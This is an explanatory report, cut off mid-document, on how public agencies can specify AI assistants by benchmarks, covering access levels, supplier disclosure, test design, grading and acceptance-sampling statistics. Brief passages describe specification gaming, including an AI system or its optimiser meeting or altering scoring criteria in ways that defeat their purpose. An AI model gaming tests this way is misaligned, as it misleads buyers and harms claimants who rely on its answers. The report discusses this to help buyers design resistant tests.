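# Specifying AI System Behaviour by Benchmarks When Buyers Cannot Inspect the Internals

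## What a buyer of an AI system can and cannot see

A buyer who specifies an AI system by benchmarks writes into the contract how well the system must do on a set of test cases, and leaves the supplier to decide how to meet that standard. This suits buyers who cannot inspect the system's internals. Many current products use large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of writing, and most companies that own the leading models keep the models' inner workings private.

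Suppose a public agency that pays housing and unemployment benefits wants an AI assistant to answer claimants' questions online. A claimant might ask whether working twelve hours a week would end her housing benefit. The agency's position as a buyer is ordinary.

Four parties have a stake in the purchase. A developer trains the underlying model. A supplier signs the contract and builds the assistant around that model, adding standing instructions, a searchable store of benefit rules and filters for unwanted answers. The agency, as the buyer, pays for the assistant and depends on how it behaves. The claimants did not choose the assistant but are harmed when it misleads them.

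An AI system's supplier can also be its developer, but US federal agencies often buy through resellers and integrators. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), requires agencies to take into account that they get less information the further the seller is from the original developer.

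### Levels of access

Buyers with the least access get documents and a demonstration. The same OMB memo requires federal agencies that buy a language model to request at least an acceptable use policy, user guides, a channel for reporting bad outputs, and a summary "card" describing the model, system or data. The cards often include benchmark scores, which the developer has usually measured itself.

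*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out higher levels of access for auditors, and *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) uses much the same division.

| Access | What the buyer can reach | What the benefits agency could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Sales material, model cards, completed questionnaires | Read the supplier's claims |
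| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Ask its own questions and mark the answers |
| Grey-box | Some internal signals, or the logs and settings of the running system | Trace a wrong answer to an outdated page in the rule store |
| White-box | The weights (the numbers that training sets) and the computations they produce | Search systematically for inputs that break the model, or train it further to bring out hidden abilities |
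| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, internal test results | Check whether its test questions were in the training data |

"Grey-box" access, the middle level, has two meanings. Casper and colleagues use the term for a partial view into the model itself, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, use it for access to a deployed system's logs, instructions and document stores, but not its weights or training data. They consider this the usual position of an organisation that runs someone else's model, but add that access is patchy in practice, so an investigator may have logs but no instructions, or weights but no training data. An agency that rents its assistant as a finished online service may not even have logs.

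Specialist evaluators seldom see much more of an AI system than buyers do, so a benefits agency has little reason to expect better access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers often limit outside testers to black-box access and give them days rather than weeks. Two expert bodies, one of them the British government's AI institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside evaluators rarely if ever receive training data, model internals or even basic documentation of the training.

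### What suppliers disclose

The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, has written the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions for suppliers about an AI product, including what it is for, what data went into it and how well it performs. More than 300 public bodies use it. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed FactSheets. Two researchers scored each one on a three-point scale for public-sector transparency published by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group. The team also interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public agencies.

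Suppliers did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 forms earning the top score. On training data, 22 forms earned the lowest score, with answers such as "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one forms gave no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure without giving a number. Suppliers that did give a figure tended to leave out the test behind it; one reported 90 percent accuracy "based on internal testing". None of the reported evaluations used a public data set, which leaves an agency little basis for comparing two products. Some suppliers answered the performance question with savings instead, such as a 70 to 90 percent cut in the time staff spend writing reports, which is useful for a manager to know but doesn't show whether the reports are correct.

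Even the fuller answers left gaps. One supplier wrote that its chatbot for residents was trained on "publicly available government webpages". The answer received a middling score, but a benefits agency reading it would not know which governments' webpages were used or whether they covered the agency's rules.

These forms are voluntary, and the coalition keeps a public register of them. They therefore show what suppliers are willing to let competitors see, and a supplier may well tell a trusted customer more in private. For this reason, several interviewees on both sides valued the FactSheet as the start of a working relationship. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend that governments use it as a starting point for questions and rely on audits, pilots and tests to judge quality.

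Buyers do not always get the information they ask for. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024, and checked their accounts against the cities' purchasing handbooks and contract templates. Suppliers often refused requests on grounds of intellectual property. They withheld weights and training data, but also accuracy figures by demographic group, and in some cases would not say whether they would train on the city's own data. When a system was behind a supplier's paywall, cities had to sign a contract before getting even black-box access.

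Buyers sometimes knew little about a system because they had not asked or checked. One city team bought a chatbot without discussing with the supplier that it might give false answers. City staff got many AI tools through free accounts, donations or small purchases on a government card, and several cities did not require anyone to review these. An official told Zick, Kortz and colleagues (2024, *AI Procurement Checklists*) about a welfare case-management product that escaped AI scrutiny because the agency had not set out to buy AI, even though an AI component set the order in which caseworkers saw the claims.

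Johnson and colleagues did find some open suppliers. One explained the limits of its drone system so frankly that the city wrote rules to keep the drones out of settings where they were inaccurate. Buyers with authority could also refuse to buy, as one IT director did when a supplier called basic performance information proprietary. In other cities, purchases could go ahead even when the people who reviewed AI objected. The sample leans towards large cities that the researchers reached through personal contacts, and it includes no suppliers. Buyers in smaller places probably see even less, since staff in the sample's smaller cities were the most likely to feel unprepared.

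### Why buyers stay at the lower levels

Suppliers have reasons to withhold information. Those interviewed by Kuehnert and colleagues pointed out that public-records laws can let competitors see what a supplier tells a city, which is a serious risk for a small firm with no legal department. They most wanted to protect their methods, which one of them called "our edge". Charnock and colleagues note that deeper access also carries technical risks, since an outsider who sees a model's output probabilities may be able to work out its size and architecture, and that supervising outsiders takes staff time. OMB accepts part of this argument and asks agencies to avoid, where practicable, terms that would force a supplier to hand over weights. Developers are disclosing less over time. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) attributes this to competition between them, but notes that some,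 such as the makers of Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek, publish at least part of what others withhold.

Often the supplier cannot see inside the system either. Many suppliers rent a model that runs on the developer's computers, and like their customers, they can only send it text and receive text back. Several suppliers told Kuehnert and colleagues in interviews that they were unable, not unwilling, to answer questions about training data.

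An agency may also lack staff who can interpret the material. Zick and colleagues studied two checklists for buying AI, one Canadian and one from the World Economic Forum, and spoke to officials who had seen them used in Canada, Brazil and Singapore. They concluded that the technical parts need an AI expert to complete and that governments do not have enough of these experts. In the study by Johnson and colleagues, a privacy specialist said her department asked suppliers for their R-squared value, a measure of how closely predictions fit the data, but did not know whether the number it got back was good.

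### Why the weights would not settle it

Even if the agency got past all of this, or chose a model whose weights anyone can download, it would hold billions of numbers, no single one of which would correspond to a rule about housing benefit. Casper and colleagues make a strong case that white-box access uncovers faults that questioning alone misses, because an auditor can calculate which inputs are likely to break the model instead of guessing. But nobody can read from the weights how often the assistant will give a claimant the right answer. Dehghantanha and Homayoun add that even a model's owner runs into limits of scale and tooling when analysing its internals.

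The weights are also only one part of the product. An answer also depends on the supplier's instructions, the rule store, the filters, chance in how the model picks its words, and any recent changes by the developer. Two assistants with identical weights will treat the same claimant differently if one of them searches last year's rules. Someone has to put questions to the assembled system to find out how it answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit mainly because a test produces concrete evidence about the specific system under examination. That evidence covers only the questions asked, and outside testing has other limits.

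### Specifying the result instead of the design

Purchasing officers distinguish between design and performance specifications. A design specification sets out how the supplier must build the system, such as which model, database and instructions to use. A performance specification sets out the result the system must achieve, such as answering at least 95% of a given set of questions correctly, and lets the supplier choose the method.

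The preference for results predates the current wave of AI. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most US federal purchasing, ranks documents that describe performance above detailed designs and below only those that a law makes compulsory. FAR's *Selecting and Developing Requirements Documents* (2026) says this is because performance specifications encourage suppliers to propose new solutions.

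The case for specifying performance rather than design is stronger for AI. A design specification is useful to a buyer who knows which design will produce the result and can check that the supplier followed it. The benefits agency does not know which training data would make a language model give sound answers on housing benefit, and if it did, it could not check that the supplier had used them. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) strongly encourages federal agencies to buy AI by performance, so that they can check suppliers' claims before the award and monitor the system after it. Agencies that attach payments to performance must first consider whether their measures are correctly tied to the outcomes they want.

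A buyer can still set design requirements that it can check from outside. For example, the agency can require that the assistant cite the rule behind each answer, or that a claimant can always reach a human caseworker.

A performance specification needs a test. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a rule for scoring the answers, for instance 200 real questions from claimants with the answers that experienced caseworkers would give. The harness is the software that feeds those questions to the assistant, records its answers and scores them. The grader is the part of the harness that decides whether an answer is correct, and it may be a program, a person or another AI model. The pass mark is the lowest score that meets the requirement; at 95 percent, the assistant needs 190 right answers out of 200. An acceptance test is the test that the assistant must pass before the agency takes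 delivery and pays. Because a model's answers vary from one run to the next, developers such as Anthropic ask each question several times. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards institute, NIST, described consistent methods as only beginning to emerge, and it was taking comments on draft guidance until the end of March 2026.

Once money depends on a stated criterion, someone can meet the criterion in a way that defeats its purpose. This is called specification gaming. Suppose a city pays a contractor to run its telephone line and requires staff to answer 90 percent of calls within twenty seconds. The contractor could meet the requirement by having staff pick up at once, say "please hold" and leave callers waiting for half an hour. With AI, the supplier may game the specification deliberately, or the system may do so without anyone at the supplier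 intending it.

Suppliers can also meet requirements for documents while defeating their purpose. In a study by Zick and colleagues, members of a Harvard research lab tried to comply with the World Economic Forum's checklist while subverting its intent, and they did so mostly by reading requirements narrowly. In one of their scenarios, a supplier of a system for prioritising vaccinations reports the age, gender, race and insurance of the patients whose data was used to build it. The buyer sees that its own population falls within those ranges and is satisfied, not knowing that it should have asked how many of the patients had weak immune systems or were frontline workers.

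A test applied literally can also fail a good system. Anthropic describes a model that failed an evaluation as written, even though it had found a better solution for the user than the test's designers had in mind.

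## Turning a need into a requirement that can be tested

The benefits agency starts with the need for claimants to be able to find out online how a change in their lives will affect their payments. The agency can't hold a supplier to the need as worded, because the two would have no agreed way to decide whether an assistant had met it. To turn the need into a testable criterion, the agency has to name the task and its users, list the failures that matter, break the task into measurable parts, collect test cases, write a scoring rule, fix the test conditions and find out how well its staff do the same work today.

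*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) gives one of the fuller accounts of how to turn a need into a testable requirement. Song took most of the method's components from established software practice, but illustrates the method with worked examples and does not test it in a controlled experiment, so we don't yet know whether it leads to better systems.

### From the need to the test cases

Song recommends a separate specification for each consequential decision, with one accountable owner. "Telling a claimant how a change in working hours affects her housing benefit" is narrow enough for one set of rules to settle, whereas "answering benefits questions" is too broad. The users also matter, because many claimants will write from a phone, some in a second language, and most will leave out facts a caseworker would ask about, such as a partner's income.

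Next the agency lists what could go wrong and ranks it by harm. Song sorts every outcome into five classes, from worst to best: a prohibited action (disclosing another claimant's payments), a wrong conclusion (telling a claimant that a job won't affect her benefit when it will), an unnecessary refusal, a justified refusal and a correct answer. Separate classes stop a good average from hiding a serious fault. In Song's example, a new version of a system raises overall accuracy from 86 to 91 percent but does 4 percent worse on a compliance rule, such as a ban on leaking personal data. A single score would favour the new version. Counting unnecessary refusals also stops an assistant from scoring well by sending every hard question to a caseworker.

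Buyers can easily overlook the risk that a system will treat missing information as a "no". If the rule store doesn't respond, for example, the assistant might tell a claimant that no rule limits her hours. Song's specifications distinguish a search that failed from one that found nothing. When required evidence is missing, the system must either withhold its conclusion and say what is missing, or pass the case to a person.

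The agency can then break the task into situations and state what it would accept in each. Song requires four kinds of situation, shown here with examples for the benefits assistant.

| Situation | Test case | Acceptable response |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | A claimant gives her hours, pay and household and asks whether her benefit will change | The correct effect, with the rule behind it |
| Borderline | Her hours vary and pass the limit in some weeks | How the rule treats varying hours, or a question about the missing weeks |
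| Faulty | The rule store does not respond | A statement that the assistant cannot check the rule, and an offer of a caseworker |
| Hostile | Someone claiming to be a caseworker asks about a neighbour's payments | A refusal |

The cases should come from questions the agency's own claimants have asked. *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI* (Royall, 2025) describes nearly 30 technology pilots in San Antonio, where classification software trained on closed campuses in the Midwest often failed in the field. Song allows invented cases early on, because they let developers find gaps before the experts have time to help, but an expert must approve each one before it enters the final test. At least two experts also label a sample independently. If they keep disagreeing, the rule is probably ambiguous, which the agency would want to know before blaming a supplier.

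Caseworkers' old replies also need checking before they are used as the answer key. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is a coding benchmark built from real software projects, and in 80 percent of its tasks the reference solution differs from the change the project adopted. Audits had often found edge cases that the original changes missed. The agency should also withhold some cases from the supplier, who could otherwise prepare for them.

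### Scoring, conditions and a baseline

Two good caseworkers will explain the same rule in different words, so a scoring rule that accepts only one wording would fail sound answers. Song therefore defines a class of acceptable outcomes. A program checks what it can, such as whether the cited rule exists and was in force that day. A person or another model judges the rest, such as whether the answer would give a claimant the right idea. The answer must pass both checks. If the grader can't reach a conclusion on a safety requirement, the answer fails. If the requirement concerns quality, Song leaves the answer out of the total and reports it separately.

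The requirement also has to fix the model version, the instructions, the rule store and how many attempts the assistant gets in the test. The number of attempts can change the result a lot. Under pass@k, the assistant gets credit for a question if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, while pass^k requires all *k* to succeed. If each attempt independently has a chance *p* of being right, the chance of credit is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* under pass@k and *p*^*k* under pass^k. For *p* = 0.9 and five attempts, that is 99.999 percent against 59 percent. A claimant can't pick the best of five answers, so pass@k overstates how often she will get a right answer. Pass^k is stricter than a single attempt and shows whether people with the same question can all rely on the answer.

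The last step is to set a baseline, because without one the agency can't tell whether 95 percent is good. It can put the same questions to its telephone staff, working at their normal speed. If they get 85 percent right, an assistant at 95 percent would be an improvement. If they get 99 percent right, the assistant would give wrong answers five times as often as they do. A freely available model with the same rule documents makes a useful second baseline. If it scores 94 percent, the agency should ask whether the supplier's assistant is worth its price. *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends "uplift" studies, which compare the same task done with and without AI. These would suit an agency that plans to give the assistant to its caseworkers first.

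A weak version of the agency's requirement might read:

> The assistant shall answer questions about housing benefit with at least 95 percent accuracy.

A supplier could meet this with easy questions of its own, a lenient grader and the best of several attempts. A stronger version closes those routes:

> The agency will test the assistant on its own set of claimants' questions about working hours and housing benefit, using the model version, instructions and rule store listed in the annex. The assistant will answer each question three times. On at least 95 percent of the questions, all three answers must state the correct effect on the benefit, cite the rule in force and ask for any missing fact that would change the result. Referring an answerable question to a caseworker counts as a failure. In a separate set of cases where the rule store is unavailable, the assistant must say so every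 time and offer to refer the claimant to a caseworker. Two caseworkers who do not know which product they are marking will score the answers, and a third will settle disagreements.

The stronger version costs more to write and run, and it covers only one kind of question. How much a score of 95 percent proves also depends on the number of questions. But the stronger version protects the supplier as well as the agency. Under the weak version, an agency that changed its mind could reject sound work by choosing harder questions or marking more harshly.

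### Requirements for systems that act

Suppose the agency later lets the assistant file a change-of-hours form for a claimant. The assistant is then an agent, an AI system that takes actions through software tools, often over several steps. A correct final message is no longer enough, because the assistant could tell the claimant the right thing and still file the wrong form.

For such systems Song proposes a "behaviour contract", which adapts design by contract, a method from conventional software engineering. Despite the name, it is a technical specification, although an agency could attach it to a legal agreement. Song writes it as *b* = (*C*, *I*, *A*, *V*, *G*):

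- *C* is the context that must hold beforehand: the claimant has logged in and the current rules are available.
- *I* is the input: a request to report new hours.
- *A* is the class of acceptable outcomes: the form filed with figures the claimant has confirmed, a justified refusal, or a handover to a caseworker.
- *V* is the verdict: a procedure for grading the whole record of steps, including the final message.
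- *G* is the operating envelope: limits on time, cost and number of actions, plus absolute prohibitions.

Each rule has a permanent number, so every test can refer to the rule it checks. The contract leaves out how the supplier builds the system, which makes it a performance specification.

Some of Song's rules cover what testing only the answers would miss. Software outside the model has to enforce permissions, so the agency should test whether that software blocks a forbidden filing even when the model attempts one. The screen counts as part of the behaviour, because an interface can show a green "Confirmed" card when the system behind it has reported insufficient evidence. If the supplier uses an automatic optimiser to improve the assistant, the optimiser may not change the criteria that determine its score.

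### Construct validity

All this work aims at construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. No instrument measures "gives reliable benefits advice" as directly as a ruler measures length. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) borrows a framework from Wallach and colleagues that separates the loose idea people have of a quality, the exact definition chosen for one purpose, the test, and the scores it produces. A buyer who goes straight from the loose idea to a test may not notice that it has skipped the definition. To the agency, an "accurate" answer could mean one that is true to the regulations, that a claimant will understand correctly, or that is complete enough to act on. An assistant can do well on one of these and badly on another.

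Benchmark makers often skip the definition too. Branford and Kraft cite Bean and colleagues' 2025 review of 445 language model benchmarks. More than half had a contested definition of what they were meant to measure or none, and slightly under half came with no evidence or argument that they measured it.

An agency can check its test during a pilot by having caseworkers review a random sample of real conversations and compare the error rate with the test result. If an assistant that scored 96 percent on the test misleads one claimant in five, the test is missing something.

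General-purpose scores rarely measure what a particular buyer needs. A broad exam tests neither this year's housing rules nor the supplier's rule store and instructions. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, including the two models at the top of Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. Specialised fields may also have few tests to choose from. CSIS counted 8,208 papers on language-model benchmarks in 2025, up from 54 in 2022, and found that only about 2 percent of the total concerned defence, mostly cyberattacks and biosecurity. An agency can still use general scores to draw up a shortlist, but not as its acceptance test.

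### How close the criterion should be to the purpose

Exact-match questions are the easiest kind of test to run. A program compares the answer with a key, so the result is repeatable and leaves little to argue about. For the agency, "What is the weekly hours limit for this benefit?" would work well. But a claimant usually also needs to know whether the limit applies to her and what she has to report, and those answers are harder to put in a key.

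Coding benchmarks have moved from checking whether a program works towards checking whether experts would accept it. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that tests whether a project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes enter the code, would merge a change written by AI. Its developer, Cognition, sells the coding agent Devin. For version 2.0, released in October 2026, more than 20 experienced maintainers each spent over 40 hours per task turning work from their own projects into tests with detailed grading criteria. A solution that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets. A score of 45 percent therefore doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 45 percent of the changes, and a buyer would need to get this distinction right in a contract.

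Many of the criteria test what Cognition calls thoroughness. If a user reports a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a related part, the system should fix both without being told. Cognition contrasts this with a task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose instructions spell out everything down to a required 5,000-fold gain in speed. Claimants' questions are more like the bug report, because someone who asks about her hours may not know that her partner's income matters too. A good assistant would raise it.

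The stricter criteria also made it easier to tell products apart. On version 1.1, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6 percent and Kimi K3 scored 44.2. On version 2.0 the scores were 45.5 and 17.7, so the gap grew from about 10 points to about 28. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1 percent for Fable 5.2.

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) comes closer still to what a buyer wants. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, it contains 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, representing over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000. Human evaluators compare each AI result with a paid professional's work, as the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as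 good. In October 2025 the best agent reached 2.5 percent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2, and about 21 percent for both Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A pass mark based on the 2025 results would have been far too low a year later.

Even this test does not cover a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on the index to correlate with real usefulness, but point out that its projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. A freelancer also has to find out what a vague client wants and deal with changes halfway through.

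The agency could use criteria at all three distances. A program could check facts such as limits and deadlines on every question. For a smaller sample, senior caseworkers could decide whether they would send the reply unchanged under the agency's name. For an even smaller sample, they could compare the assistant's reply with a colleague's, without knowing which is which. The closer criteria take more staff time and leave more room for dispute, so the supplier will reasonably want to know who the judges are and how often they agree.

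### How official bodies frame the job

In March 2026 the US Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence invited companies to propose a common harness and a method for building benchmarks, under the name MYSTIC DEPOT. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, the method must identify the capabilities that a mission needs, break them into measurable tasks, create realistic scenarios, define clear scoring and set baselines using open models. The agency's sequence is nearly the same. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness' to standardize testing* quotes another item on the list, "gaming resistance".

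The solicitation also requires the harness to simulate poor network connections and attacks on the model, which ordinary benchmarks leave out. Peck, a defence journalist, reports that the harness must compare people alone, AI alone and the two together, and must not systematically favour particular suppliers or designs. Proposals were due by March 24, and the government does not appear to have announced an award.

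The department's timetable limits the time for such testing. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, published in August 2026, reports that a January strategy requires the Pentagon to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of their release. The article argues that hurried evaluation defeats the purpose, because operators stop trusting models when nobody has established how they fail.

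NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, has three parts: defining the objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. It is mainly for technical staff, but NIST also asked procurement specialists for comments. NIST says automated benchmarks are particularly useful when time, expertise or money is short, but cannot meet every evaluation objective. The document was still an initial public draft in June 2026.

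A second draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2, August 2026), starts from the evaluating organisation's own goals. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The framework sets out a four-stage method for designing a tailored assessment, in which an AI system goes through several "events", like a decathlete, to produce data on the qualities the organisation wants to measure. The comment period ran until October 6, 2026. AI 800-2 is voluntary guidance and AI 200-2 is a framework to apply as needed, so an agency would have to write either one into the contract to make it binding on a supplier.

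### Shared benchmarks and whose choices they contain

A small agency can't easily pay for 40 hours of expert work on each test case. Royall therefore argues for shared public benchmarks and cooperative purchasing, in which several governments buy through one competitively awarded contract. San Antonio put requirements based on its pilots into its own purchases but found it had too little market power to make them work. Under a joint contract, a supplier that met the benchmark could sell to many cities at once, which would also help small firms that can't afford a separate test for each customer. The GovAI Coalition has begun drafting shared contract templates and looking for suitable joint purchases.

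The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* makes a similar case for US defence. It proposes a central collection of benchmarks, $10 million more for testing and research, and a requirement that suppliers take part in benchmarking before the government awards a contract. The central collection would let officials compare results over time and reuse tests for similar work.

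Branford and Kraft object that a benchmark contains its makers' choices, and that wide adoption makes those choices look like neutral facts. They cite an analysis of 20 question-answering benchmarks, several of which had too many questions about men and Western places. Makers can also have financial ties to the companies they test. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark built by Epoch AI, and the two kept their partnership quiet until OpenAI announced a model with a record FrontierMath score. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal.

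When agencies use a shared test to choose what to buy, a gap in the test could affect all of them. Suppose 3 percent of the questions in a housing-benefit benchmark concern families with a disabled child. An assistant could get all of those wrong and still score 97 percent, and suppliers would have little reason to fix the errors. The families would have had no say in the test and might not know it existed.

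Defenders of benchmarks can answer that a purchase made without one also reflects someone's choices, usually the supplier's. The FactSheets showed that suppliers often report no results unless they have to. Claimants' advisers can at least read a published test and object to what it leaves out. CSIS also wants a collection of competing benchmarks, so that no single benchmark maker's view prevails.

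Branford and Kraft want evaluation that is local, specific to a use, repeated over time and open to challenge by the people it affects. An agency that writes its own requirement can come much closer to this than one that copies a public leaderboard, provided it invites claimants and their advisers to help choose the test cases. The difficulty is cost, which agencies could reduce by sharing the harness and the questions on national rules. They could also disclose who paid for these. Each agency could then add cases from its own claimants and set a separate pass mark for each group whose results an average would hide.

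## Choosing the pass mark and the number of test cases

Suppose the assistant answers 190 of 200 test questions correctly. Its accuracy over all the questions claimants might ask could be higher or lower, because a different 200 questions would have given a slightly different score. An acceptance test relies on a sample, so the benefits agency has to choose how often it is willing to decide wrongly.

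### Reading a score as a range

A confidence interval is the range of true accuracy rates that fit reasonably well with a test result. The textbook formula for 95 percent confidence is:

*p̂* ± 1.96 × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*) / *n*)

Here *p̂* is the share of right answers and *n* is the number of questions. For 190 right answers out of 200, the formula gives 0.95 ± 0.03, or 92 to 98 percent. The 95 percent confidence level means that if the agency repeated the test many times with fresh random samples, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true accuracy.

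The textbook formula breaks down for very reliable systems. If the assistant makes no errors, the part under the root is zero and the interval has no width, as though 20 faultless answers proved perfection. The Wilson interval avoids this:

(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

For 190 passes out of 200, the 95 percent Wilson interval runs from 91.0 to 97.3 percent. Another method, the "exact" interval, finds the error rates at which the observed result would just become improbable. NIST notes that, despite its name, it is no more accurate than Wilson's. Small samples give wide intervals with any method. In an example from NIST's statistics handbook, a sample of 20 items gives a 90 percent interval of 7 to 40 percent defective.

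The acceptable margin of error depends on what the agency is measuring. McGrath and Burke (2024), in *Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events*, argue for judging the margin against the size of the proportion. A margin of one percentage point is narrow for an accuracy of about 95 percent but too wide to be useful for a serious-error rate of about 0.2 percent.

Reaching a pass mark of 190 out of 200 therefore does not show that the assistant is right 95 percent of the time. An assistant with a true accuracy of 93 percent would reach 190 about 17 percent of the time, and one with exactly 95 percent would fall short about 42 percent of the time. To show with 95 percent confidence that accuracy is above 95 percent, the agency would need 196 right answers out of 200. The pass mark has to be higher than the accuracy the agency needs, although the gap shrinks as the number of questions grows.

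### Buyer's risk and supplier's risk

Industrial buyers faced the same problem when they accepted or rejected whole shipments after inspecting a few items. The buyer's risk is the probability that a bad product passes, and the supplier's risk is the probability that a good one fails. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Acceptance Sampling Plans* (1973) calls these "purchaser" and "supplier" risk. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* calls them consumer's and producer's risk, and gives 1 to 20 percent as the typical range for each.

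Neither risk can be calculated until the two sides put numbers on "bad" and "good". Suppose the agency defines a serious error as an answer that could cost a claimant money or reveal her data. It decides that a system making serious errors in 1 percent of cases is bad, and agrees with the supplier that one making them in 0.2 percent of cases is good. A test plan must then specify how many cases to run and how many serious errors to allow.

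The simplest plan allows no errors. If the true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the probability of *n* cases without an error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To keep the buyer's risk at 5 percent, the agency needs the smallest *n* for which 0.99^*n* is no more than 0.05. Since log 0.05 / log 0.99 is 298.07, the test needs 299 cases. *Pocket Stats, part 3*, a trade column from Process Excellence Network, gives the same figure for inspecting manufactured goods, where 299 tests without a failure give 95 percent confidence of 99 percent reliability.

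This plan often rejects suppliers with good systems. A system with a true error rate of 0.2 percent has a 0.998^299, or about 55 percent, chance of getting through 299 cases without an error. It fails about 45 percent of the time, even though its error rate is one-fifth that of the system the agency wants to keep out.

Allowing a few errors in a longer test helps the supplier without weakening the agency's protection. The probability of exactly *k* errors in *n* cases is C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* cases go wrong. With 628 cases and at most two errors allowed, the agency adds the probabilities of zero, one and two errors:

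- For the bad system (*p* = 1 percent): 0.002 + 0.012 + 0.036 = 0.050.
- For the good system (*p* = 0.2 percent): 0.284 + 0.358 + 0.225 = 0.867.

The bad system still passes only 5 percent of the time, and the good one now passes about 87 percent. The same calculation gives the other plans in this table, which all keep the buyer's risk at 5 percent.

| Serious errors allowed | Cases needed | Chance that the good system passes |
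|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 628 | 87% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 98% |

The longer test costs more to mark. If two caseworkers each spend ten minutes marking an answer, 299 cases take about 100 hours of their time and 628 take about 209. The longer test may still be worth the money to the agency, because a supplier that expects a 45 percent chance of failing the shorter one, even if it is run fairly, will raise its price or not bid, especially if its whole payment depends on passing.

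A system whose true error rate falls between "good" and "bad" could either pass or fail. An assistant with a true error rate of 0.5 percent meets the requirement of fewer than 1 percent, but it would pass the 628-case test only 39 percent of the time. Before they sign, both sides can check these chances on an operating characteristic curve, which plots the chance of passing against the true error rate.

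Buyers also need to fix the rule in advance. Suppose the agency runs the 299-case test, finds one or two errors, and then extends the test to 628 cases with two errors allowed. The bad system now has two ways to pass, and the buyer's risk rises from 5 percent to about 8 percent. Inspectors use plans with a second sample, but they calculate the risk for both stages together. Stopping the 628-case test at the third error doesn't change the risk, because the system has already failed. The 5 percent also assumes a single attempt, so a supplier that tries many variants and submits the one that scores best has a better chance of passing.

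With a buyer's risk of 5 percent, the share of accepted systems that are bad can be much higher than 5 percent. If 90 of 100 systems on offer have an error rate of 1 percent and the other ten have a rate of 0.2 percent, the 628-case test will pass about 4.5 bad systems and 8.7 good ones, so about a third of the accepted systems will be bad. An agency that buys in a market where most systems are bad therefore needs a stricter test or other evidence about the supplier.

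### Cases that resemble one another

The calculations above treat each case as separate evidence. Test writers often produce many cases by rewording a few, and an assistant that misunderstands a rule about varying hours will tend to get every version of a question about that rule wrong.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of cases in each group of similar ones. *ρ* measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose the agency turns 30 real questions into 300 by writing ten versions of each, and *ρ* is 0.5. The design effect is then 5.5, so the 300 cases carry about as much information as 55 independent ones. If the system passes them all, the agency can claim an error rate below about 5 percent, rather than 1 percent. If the versions of each question always succeed or fail together,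 the agency effectively has 30 cases and can claim only a rate below about 10 percent.

The agency cannot estimate *ρ* from a faultless run, since every result is the same. It is safer to draw 299 or 628 different questions from different claimants and to use reworded versions to check separately whether wording changes the answer.

### Answers that vary between runs

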